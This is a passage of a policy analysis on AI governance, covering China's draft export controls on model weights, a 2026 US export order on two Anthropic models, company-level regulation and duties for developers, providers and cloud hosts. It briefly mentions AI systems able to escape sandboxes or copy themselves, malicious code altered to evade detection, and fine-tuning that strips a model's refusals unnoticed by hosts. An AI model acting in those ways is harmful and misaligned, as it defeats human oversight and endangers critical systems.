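The strongest Chinese open models also fall between the EU and California thresholds. ChinaTalk (2026), citing estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the Chinese models with the most training compute used roughly 2×10^25 FLOP. That is twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk but only a fifth of California's. However, Chinese companies have less computing power than American ones, so they have good reason to use it more efficiently.

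### What Announcement 48 would control

China may soon regulate the export of model weights. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which proposes additions to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The draft covers 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power (商务部, 2026).

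The ministries would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*. The entry that matters most for open weights is in the licence group. It covers the "core technology" of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

- its developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
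- it is among the world's top ten in public evaluations when the export takes place.

Core technology includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code, the model's design, and methods for training it or running it more efficiently. A company could therefore need a licence to send its training methods to a foreign partner, even if it did not send the model.

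The threshold of 10^26 operations is the same as in SB 53, and ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model that had reached it by 20 October. But four recent Chinese models have more than 2 trillion parameters. They include Kimi K3, from the start-up Moonshot, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models.

A model can pass the test for size and fall far short of the one for computing power because of a design called mixture of experts. Such a model consists of many parts and uses only a few of them to process each token. One of the Qwen models is called Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which by Alibaba's naming convention means that it has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion at a time. In the estimate *6 × N × D*, *N* is then 95 billion, and the model would reach 10^26 operations only after training on

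10^26 / (6 × 9.5×10^10) ≈ 1.8×10^14 tokens

A very large model that uses only some of its parameters for each token can need about 175 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, while a model of the same size that uses all of them would need about 7 trillion. A law that counts only operations can thus miss very large Chinese models. However, ChinaTalk points out that a developer could avoid the 2-trillion-parameter rule by keeping its model just below that size.

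The top-ten test is much vaguer. The draft mentions overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety and training efficiency, but does not specify whose rankings count. Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, gives the example of DeepInfer, software for running models efficiently that DeepSeek published four days after the announcement. It supports a model that was then the most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. If the ministries accept OpenRouter's ranking, DeepInfer could be core technology that needs a licence.

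Another entry restricts models based on their training data. Chinese law classifies some data as "important" and a smaller group as "core", meaning that a leak could do particularly serious harm to, for example, political security or the economy. The draft would ban exports of large models that a company trained on core data and offers as a service. It would require a licence for models trained on important data, even if the data never left China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exceptions. One is for important data that anyone can legally obtain. The other is for models in which important data make up no more than 0.1% of the training data, provided that the model does not reproduce them and meets other conditions.

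### The bans on cyber-capable systems

The draft would also ban exports of some technology for generating malicious code and changing it to avoid detection. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says the ban covers technology that meets specified performance thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence systems or core government systems. Colville adds that whether a system can escape a sandbox or copy itself is also a factor in the draft. The ministries would also ban exports of high-performance agents intended mainly for use in those infrastructure, defence or government systems.

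Software that finds security flaws would only need a licence, perhaps because companies also use it to protect their own systems.

These entries could give Chinese developers a reason to run tests that the filing standard does not require. National Law Review (2026) reports that the commerce ministry expects exporters to decide for themselves whether a listed technology is involved. A developer can't know whether its model generates working malicious code at the specified success rate without testing it. However, this reason applies only to companies that want to export the technology, and a company might prefer not to test thoroughly.

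### One model, four ways abroad

Now suppose the developer is Chinese and its model has 2.4 trillion parameters. The developer used no important or core data and has not yet published the weights. The model needs a licence under the draft because of its size, even though the developer trained it with less than 10^26 operations.

| How the model reaches users abroad | What leaves China | Registration now | Under the draft |
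|---|---|---|---|
| A Brazilian company calls the API on servers in China | Answers | Probably none | Not a technology export |
| The developer copies the weights to its own data centre in Singapore and serves customers from there | Weights, but the developer keeps them | Unclear | Export; may qualify for an automatic licence |
| A German bank pays for a copy of the weights to run on its own machines | Weights | Required | Export; ordinary licence |
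| The developer publishes the weights for anyone to download | Weights | Probably required | Export; automatic licence |

A Brazilian company that uses a restricted model through an API sends questions and receives answers without obtaining the model. The commerce ministry's spokesman said that access through an API, an app, a website or online software would fall outside the export rules, according to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). He said the rules would also exclude "lightweight" versions that run on a user's own device, but the ministry has not defined "lightweight". A compressed model on a phone probably qualifies, but a nearly complete one on a company's server may not.

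When the developer copies its weights to Singapore, it exports technology even though it never gives the weights to another company. The spokesman said a developer's own cloud abroad could qualify for an automatic licence if the risk was fairly easy to control. Customers in Singapore would notice no difference if the service ran in China, so a company has to check where its weights are stored as well as what it sells.

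The German bank would get the weights themselves. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that this is an export even if the developer keeps the intellectual property and only licenses the bank to use the model. For technology that already needs a licence, National Law Review says the exporter must obtain a letter of intent before serious negotiations and then apply for the licence. The bank might prefer to use the API rather than wait.

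The draft makes it easier for the developer to publish the weights for everyone than to sell them to the bank. The spokesman listed open-sourcing among the activities that would get an automatic licence and said that a company could basically export as soon as it had reported. Once the weights were public, they would no longer be on the list, because the draft excludes technology already in the public domain. The developer could then help the bank install them without an ordinary licence, though it would lose the chance to sell exclusive access.

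The exclusion does not cover a model's first release, as National Law Review points out, because the weights are not yet public. The developer would still have to apply for the automatic licence. Nobody yet knows how long that would take, because China has no procedure for automatic technology licences. Colville notes that automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. A similar wait would be a nuisance for a company competing to release its model first, but it would not stop the release.

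If the developer had trained the model on core data, it could not export the weights at all. It is less clear whether the developer could offer the model over an API, because the spokesman excluded online services only when referring to models in the licence group.

### Registration already applies

The licences and bans are only proposals, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, including exports already under way on that date. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology to someone abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or lets a foreign party become its owner or gain control of it. The ministry can also require registration in other situations.

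Publishing weights seems to count as an export, since an open licence lets people abroad use the technology, but the announcement's examples do not include open-sourcing. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form has a space for exports made without a contract, which could be meant for open releases. It is harder to judge whether using the Singapore data centre counts. If the developer owns the centre directly, it is not licensing its model to anyone, but if a local subsidiary runs the centre, the subsidiary may count as a foreign licensee.

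Exporters must state on the form who will receive the technology, where the recipients are, what they will use it for and how much they will pay. Companies are notifying the ministry when they register, not asking for permission, but the ministry still learns which of them send their models abroad and how. ChinaTalk believes that officials will use this information to decide what to license. No earlier revision of the catalogue came with a registration requirement.

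The ministries accepted comments on the draft until 15 November and do not seem to have adopted it by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on 1 December, says the final scope is undecided, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, also describes the changes as proposed. This is only weak evidence, because both law firms may have written their articles before those dates. The registration requirement lasts until a revised catalogue takes effect.

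The delay may have encouraged some companies to publish sooner. The final controls would not cover anything already public when they take effect, so a company with a very large model nearly ready has a reason to release it quickly, perhaps with less testing.

### A duty on whoever holds the technology

Announcement 48 regulates whoever exports the technology. This will often be the model developer, but it could also be a cloud company that stores the weights or a firm that has bought the rights to them. A Chinese start-up that only calls a model's API has no weights to export, even if it has millions of users abroad. But a small laboratory with no users would need a licence to send listed weights to a partner in France.

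The announcement therefore covers developers that publish weights without running a service, which the Interim Measures probably miss. But it covers them only because the weights cross the border. Two companies in Shanghai could share the same weights without registering, and a developer could use its most capable model internally for years. The ban on exporting malicious-code technology also would not prevent a Chinese company from developing it.

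For the same reason, an export licence does little to protect people in China from an open-weight model. Users in Chengdu and Berlin can both download the weights from a public website. They would be safer if officials refused the licence and the developer kept the model private, but not if officials granted the licence automatically.

The controls can also affect who owns a developer. In December 2025, the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Chinese authorities reviewed the deal and had the companies reverse it. ChinaTalk argues that the rule on changes of ownership formalises this approach, because future deals like this could need an export licence wherever the company is headquartered.

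### Safety or industrial secrets?

The commerce ministry presents the draft partly as a safety measure. In a statement reprinted by 金融界, a Chinese financial news site, the ministry says the draft aims to prevent loss of control and the improper spread of technology. Its spokesman told Xinhua that the malicious-code technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure, and could endanger national security if non-state actors or malicious organisations obtained it. He also said controls would help keep AI under human control. The ban supports this explanation, because a government interested only in trade secrets would have little reason to ask whether a system can copy itself or escape a sandbox.

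Much of the list has little to do with danger, however. It includes chip designs, ways to connect more than 10,000 AI chips, and software that translates between Chinese and the languages of China's ethnic minorities. A model could need a licence because many people use it or because its developer trained it efficiently, which suggests that it is valuable but not that it could help anyone build a weapon. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say the purpose is to protect national security and prevent the outflow of core technologies. ChinaTalk likewise interprets the entries on frontier models, chips and computing clusters as mainly about intellectual property, and those on training data and hacking as mainly about state security.

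The treatment of APIs fits both explanations. A foreign customer who uses an API can't copy the developer's methods, and the developer can monitor the customer and close the account if it finds an attack. Neither explanation fits the treatment of open-sourcing very well, since publishing the weights reveals the secrets in them and gives up any control over misuse. That treatment is easier to explain as trade policy. Free models have brought Chinese companies users worldwide, and the spokesman promised extra help for technology sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Officials may want to keep those advantages and still be able to stop a particular release.

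Chinese leaders may not separate safety from secrecy as sharply as this discussion does. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security.

The first reported cases do not show officials using the rules to hold back models. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account connected to China's state broadcaster wrote that two prominent companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed registration and the procedures for open-sourcing and for authorising use abroad. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) calls this an approval, but the post it quotes does not use that word, and registration does not require approval. The post was meant to reassure the industry, and it gives no sign that anyone tested the companies' models for dangerous capabilities.

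Officials could make the process stricter without changing the text. Colville argues that the ministries have given themselves the power to delay, block or redirect releases of China's best open models, even if they now intend mainly to monitor them. The commerce ministry already disrupted the world's supply of rare earths in 2025 by processing export licences slowly. The ministries could use their power over model releases to block a Chinese model capable of breaking into well-protected systems before its release, which no later rule could undo. But officials would first have to know what the model could do, and the registration form is not designed to collect that information.

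### The American order of June 2026

The United States briefly imposed a very different kind of export control. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that two of the company's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were immediately subject to export controls. Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre describes the order in its trade digest *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (June 2026). The controls applied to everyone outside the United States and all foreigners inside it, and Anthropic would have needed a separate licence for each transaction.

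Anthropic cut off all its customers within hours, including Americans, and said this was the only way to make sure it complied. An online service may know a customer's email address and card number but not their nationality, and an American company that uses the API may have foreign employees.

The customers used these models as a service and had never held the weights. China's draft would not restrict that kind of access. Under the Chinese approach, Anthropic could have kept serving foreign customers from its American servers and would have needed a licence only to send the weights abroad. The American order was stricter because a foreign government or criminal can do harm with a hacking model's answers alone. The order also disrupted the work of research laboratories, start-ups and other companies that used the models.

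The order's main advantage was speed. Anthropic could stop the service in an evening and restart it later because it controlled the servers that held the weights. If it had published the weights, the order could have prevented new downloads from Anthropic's website, but everyone who already had a copy could have kept using the model. Customers of an open-weight model would therefore have avoided the interruption.

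The legal basis for the order is uncertain. The Shenzhen digest suggests that the Commerce Department relied on an entry for model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of export controls from January 2025. But the department later said that it had never enforced that rule, and formally repealed it on 16 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Either the digest's suggestion is wrong or the department does not count the order as enforcement. The November measure again restricts remote use. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world if they would give companies from China and certain other countries remote access to more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips supply.

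The order on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks. In late June, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. According to a July issue of the Shenzhen digest, Anthropic promised in return to look for security risks in its models and deal with them promptly, to work with the government on standards and release procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity.

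Those promises resemble the duties that other laws place on developers and service providers, but they came from a negotiation with one company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he supported thorough safety tests but strongly disliked the government choosing companies' customers. OpenAI had also delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 under similar pressure, at first giving access only to a few partners that officials had vetted. Altman's objection has some force, because a company cannot prepare for an unexpected letter on a Friday evening as it could for a published threshold.

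## Proposals to share duties or regulate the whole company

The laws described so far attach duties to a model, a service or an export. Some proposals would instead regulate a large AI company as a whole, give each firm in the supply chain its own duties, or rely on firms to pass duties to each other by contract.

### Regulating the whole company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law on the most powerful AI should apply to the companies that develop it, whichever models they are working on. Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

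They doubt that training compute will remain a good sign of which developers to watch. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better when given more computing power to do so. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding, although its training almost certainly used too little computing power for SB 1047 to cover it.

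Training compute is also hard to count. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed training run from an earlier checkpoint, and a law has to specify whether that computing power counts toward the threshold. States could set different rules, and a developer could arrange its training to stay just below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the list of companies at the frontier, and what they spend, to change much more slowly than the models.

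Some risks also don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might have a skilled agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that does, and the danger may appear only when the two work together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a pill rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight.

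This approach helps most with internal use, because a company that spends enough has duties before it releases anything. It might have to disclose regularly whether it has found major new capabilities in any system it is training, storing or running, and report big decisions in between. Nobody would have to settle whether a research model is "on the market", the question that complicated the EU's response to the Hugging Face attack. But the law would still need a definition of an incident that covers such attacks, which SB 53 seems to lack.

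SB 53 is partly a law of this kind. Computing power and revenue determine which companies it covers, but many of its duties concern the company's conduct, including its security, internal use of models and treatment of whistleblowers. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example spends $3 billion a year on AI research. Under the proposed rule, it would have duties when it runs its own chatbot, sells API access or uses a model internally. It would also have to consider the risks before publishing a model's weights. The start-up with the tutoring app and the firm that fine-tunes a downloaded copy would have no duties, because both spend far less than $1 billion. The approach therefore needs other rules for misuse of their services.

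A related idea is to give a self-regulatory organisation power over all frontier developers. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the US executive branch is considering one. The organisation's rules would have the force of law, and members could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The article acknowledges that the industry might capture such a body, but argues that careful design could limit the danger.

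### Small firms, split firms and firms that move

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from the working group that Newsom convened after his veto, advises against general thresholds based on a company's size. It points out that small companies, such as DeepSeek, can build influential and potentially risky models. Such thresholds could also cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

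The second problem hardly affects Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule, since a bank's ordinary spending would not count towards the $1 billion. The first does affect it, because they accept that models well behind the frontier might one day help many people make biological weapons, and they admit that they have no very good answer for the companies that build them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of leading developers, suggests a partial solution in which a company could qualify by meeting any one of several thresholds, some of them for specific risks. A laboratory with a modest budget but a powerful biology model could then have duties.

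The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI start-ups, prefers revenue as the measure. Its *what counts as an ai startup* argues that total training cost is nearly impossible to measure when developers combine parts built elsewhere, and that revenue shows when a product has found real users. Using revenue is a reasonable way to protect start-ups, but it works badly for models used internally, because a laboratory could raise billions from investors and build a very capable model while having no revenue. SB 53 has the same weakness, since its heavier duties depend on revenue.

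A company might try to get under a spending threshold by dividing itself, for example by splitting $1.8 billion of research spending between two subsidiaries that spend $900 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, as in banking, and that the split would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. SB 53 likewise adds affiliates' revenue together.

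Creative accounting may be harder to spot. A company could describe research as product maintenance, or leave out failed experiments. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that excluding abandoned work would let developers hide substantial parts of a model's development from oversight. Outsiders also can't easily check a private company's budget. The California working group mentions that compliance was poor under earlier AI rules in New York, which let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered.

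Moving abroad is a more serious way to avoid regulation. A government can require foreign companies to follow its rules if they want to sell to its citizens, but it has little power over a laboratory that leaves the country and uses its models only internally. China's new registration rule would at least alert officials if a Chinese developer transferred listed technology to a company abroad.

### Dividing duties by role

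Chinese legal scholars have proposed laws that give separate duties to developers and service providers. The best known is the Model AI Law, written by a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) translates the first version, released in August 2023, into English. The Model Law would create a dedicated AI regulator, place special obligations on foundation models and require licences for high-risk activities, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

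Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law wrote a rival draft. It sets out when developers, providers and users are each liable for misuse, according to *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Neither draft is official, but both would cover developers that don't offer a public service, which the Interim Measures leave out.

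The table illustrates how a law of this kind could divide the work on the four routes. It does not follow either draft.

| Route | Developer | Service provider | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own chatbot | Tests for dangerous capabilities and secures the weights | The developer again: checks accounts, handles complaints and reports misuse | Verifies its customer if the developer rents the machines |
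| Tutoring app on the API | Tests the model, supplies documents and filters API traffic | Start-up checks accounts and responds to warnings | Same as above |
| Fine-tuned download | Before release, tests what happens if someone removes the refusals | Third firm retests the safeguards and monitors its users | Verifies the third firm, unless it owns its machines |
| Internal use | Tests and contains the model and reports incidents | None | Reports very large training runs on rented machines |

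Compared with a law that names only one party, this arrangement better matches each firm's duties to what it can do. It is also more complicated, because a developer that runs its own chatbot has two sets of duties and the regulator has to supervise many more firms than it would under Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule. Once a model's weights are public, the arrangement gives nobody duties covering a hobbyist's private copy.

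### China's plans for an AI law

China has no comprehensive AI law and does not seem close to passing one. The National People's Congress Standing Committee, which passes most Chinese laws, published its 2026 legislative plan on 11 May. In the plan, quoted in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026), the committee asked the relevant bodies to study and draft legislation on the healthy development of AI, which it would consider "as appropriate". In its own plan, published the same day, the government promised to speed up comprehensive AI legislation. But the translation in National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) shows no AI law among the 14 drafts that the government meant to submit that year.

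On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, again promised faster work on a basic and comprehensive AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Three days later, the Standing Committee ended a session in which it passed laws on subjects including cross-border corruption and Antarctica. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) mentions AI only in reporting that the committee ratified the agreement setting up the World AI Cooperation Organization.

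There are signs that a future law would divide duties between developers and service providers. The South Korean broadcaster SBS (2026) reports that Wang wanted both AI developers and operators to strengthen risk management and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily that legislation over the next three to five years should separate the responsibilities of developers, providers and users. He prefers to solve specific problems with narrow rules first, then write a general law once officials understand the technology better.

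In the meantime, narrower documents may add duties for developers. On 26 November the National Data Administration published draft opinions on data for AI. The technology site IT之家 (2026) reprints a passage under which AI companies, "as technology providers", should take reasonable measures against illegal output and set up channels for complaints. Companies that had done so could cite this as grounds for reduced liability. The term "technology providers" could include a developer that runs no public service, which would go beyond the Interim Measures. But the draft concentrates on illegal content and infringements, and doesn't require anyone to test for dangerous capabilities.

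### Duties on hosts

Some proposals would also give duties to hosts, since they control the machines. The simplest duty is to check who their customers are, as banks do. Other proposals would have hosts report very large training runs or watch for signs of misuse.

The United States briefly went some way in this direction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a presidential order of October 2023 that imposed reporting requirements on cloud companies with clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second and with very fast connections between machines. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach SB 53's threshold in

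10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

In practice it would take longer, because clusters never run at full speed. A host would almost certainly notice one customer using that much equipment for weeks. But the fine-tuning job from the earlier example, at 4.2×10^18 FLOP, would take the same cluster a twentieth of a second, or a little over an hour on a single chip that performs 10^15 operations per second. The host would see nothing unusual, even if the customer was training the model to stop refusing requests.

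Monitoring what customers do with finished models is even harder. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reviews several methods. Critics have argued that identity checks conflict with privacy rules. Automated checks of what a model reads and writes are difficult when a customer rents bare machines or does highly confidential work, and may need better technology for analysing data without revealing it. A host could instead look for unusual computing patterns, since searching software for flaws can take a lot of computing power, but according to the paper, such misuse may not stand out from ordinary heavy use.

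A host with strict checks also loses customers to one without them. A customer refused by a French cloud company can split the work between two others or buy a few chips. Duties on hosts therefore help most with large training runs, including a developer's internal ones, and least with small copies of open-weight models. They add little when a developer owns its data centres, because the host is then the company the regulator is trying to check.

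### Passing duties on by contract

A law that names one party can still affect others, because the regulated party will ask its business partners for help. Suppose the start-up with the tutoring app is in China, where it is responsible as the producer of what the app writes. Its lawyer might proceed like this:

1. List the duties that the start-up can't perform alone. It can block a forbidden answer, but it can't retrain the model or explain to officials where the training data came from.
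2. Ask the developer for documents, such as the model's filing number, a description of the training data and advance notice of updates.
3. Ask for warranties, which are promises that certain facts are true. The developer might warrant that it obtained its data lawfully, and would owe compensation if that proved false.
4. Ask for filters against forbidden content, and for repairs within, say, 48 hours when the start-up reports an answer it can't block itself.
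5. Agree who pays if officials suspend the app or a user sues because of a fault in the model.

The developer now has a commercial reason to do things that the Interim Measures require of the start-up. But the start-up remains answerable to the state. If the developer breaks its promise, officials can still suspend the app, and the start-up has to recover its losses afterwards.

Western laws instead place the duty first on the developer, which may pass it on to the start-up by contract. A developer that has to reduce the risk of cyberattacks can't see who uses the start-up's tutoring app, so its terms for API customers may forbid hacking and require the start-up to put the same ban in its own user terms. They may also require the start-up to identify each user by a code, keep logs and investigate a warning within a day. If the start-up ignores a warning, the developer can cut off its access,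 a threat that works faster than a lawsuit.

The American order against Anthropic in June 2026 shows how suddenly a duty on one company can affect the businesses that build on its models.

### Unequal bargaining power

A small start-up is unlikely to get all the promises on its lawyer's list. A developer with thousands of API customers usually offers standard terms, and customers who dislike them can only go elsewhere. These terms often limit the developer's liability. If the start-up pays 2,000 yuan a month and the limit is one year's fees, it can recover at most 24,000 yuan. If a fault in the model then leads officials to suspend the app and the start-up loses 300,000 yuan, it bears at least 92% of the loss, even though only the developer could have prevented the fault. The developer therefore has little reason to spend money on preventing such faults.

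A large bank can negotiate better terms, and competition may help smaller customers a little. But a start-up that has spent a year adapting its product to one model can't easily switch to another.

When a model is free to download, the developer and the firm that fine-tunes it may never negotiate terms. Common open-source licences disclaim all warranties, and the firm has paid nothing and has no one to turn to for fixes. The developer's terms may forbid misuse, but the developer has few ways to enforce them. On the internal route, there is no service provider or integrator to make demands. A cloud host or an outside testing company might have a contract with the developer, but neither has much reason to ask for protections for the public.

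The law can strengthen the weaker party in a negotiation by fixing some terms in advance, as the EU's documentation duty does for integrators. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that the AI Act goes further for high-risk systems. When another firm takes over as provider of such a system under Article 25, the original provider must cooperate closely and supply the information and technical access that the new provider needs. A start-up doesn't have to negotiate for these rights, although it may still have to sue to enforce them.

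### Does everyone rely on someone else?

Giving several parties the same duty also risks what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which people may do less when they believe others will act. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students talking over an intercom heard another participant apparently having a seizure. Among those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear.

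Results from laboratory experiments with students may not apply to companies, and there is little direct evidence from AI supply chains. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left models with internet access during hacking tests, which shows that two expert firms can both miss a basic precaution. But this is one case, and the cause may have been poor communication.

The food industry offers a clearer example. In 2008 and 2009, contaminated products from the Peanut Corporation of America made more than 700 people ill with salmonella, and nine died. Kellogg, which used the company's peanut paste, had relied on an inspection firm that the peanut company paid, and that firm had rated the factory "superior". Nestlé had sent its own inspectors years earlier and refused to buy. Both companies were responsible for the safety of their own food. Shared duties may therefore lead some firms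 to rely on others' checks, but they also gave Nestlé a reason to do its own.

Reporting duties have a similar problem. The California working group cites evidence that few people comply even with mandatory rules on reporting bad reactions to vaccines. In the United States, doctors and manufacturers both have such duties, so each may expect the other to report. But forgetfulness and paperwork could explain the low rates equally well. The group recommends requiring AI developers to report and letting users do so voluntarily, which at least makes clear who must report.

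Sharing a duty between two firms can be worse than placing it on one if each firm relies on the other and does less. Suppose a careful filter stops 90% of dangerous requests, so 10% get through. If the developer and the start-up both run careful filters that make unrelated mistakes, only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, get through. If each relies on the other and runs a cheaper filter that stops 70%, 9% get through, which is barely better than one careful filter. If each filter stops only 60%, 16% get through, which is worse than one careful filter. Real filters often miss the same requests, so a second one usually helps less than in this example.

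A law can reduce each firm's temptation to leave the work to the other by giving them different tasks that a regulator can check separately. It could require the developer to show its results from tests for dangerous capabilities, and the start-up to show records of how quickly it acted on warnings. Neither could then excuse missing results or records by pointing to the other's work. Where both must do the same task, such as filtering requests, the regulator could test each firm's filter with the other's switched off.
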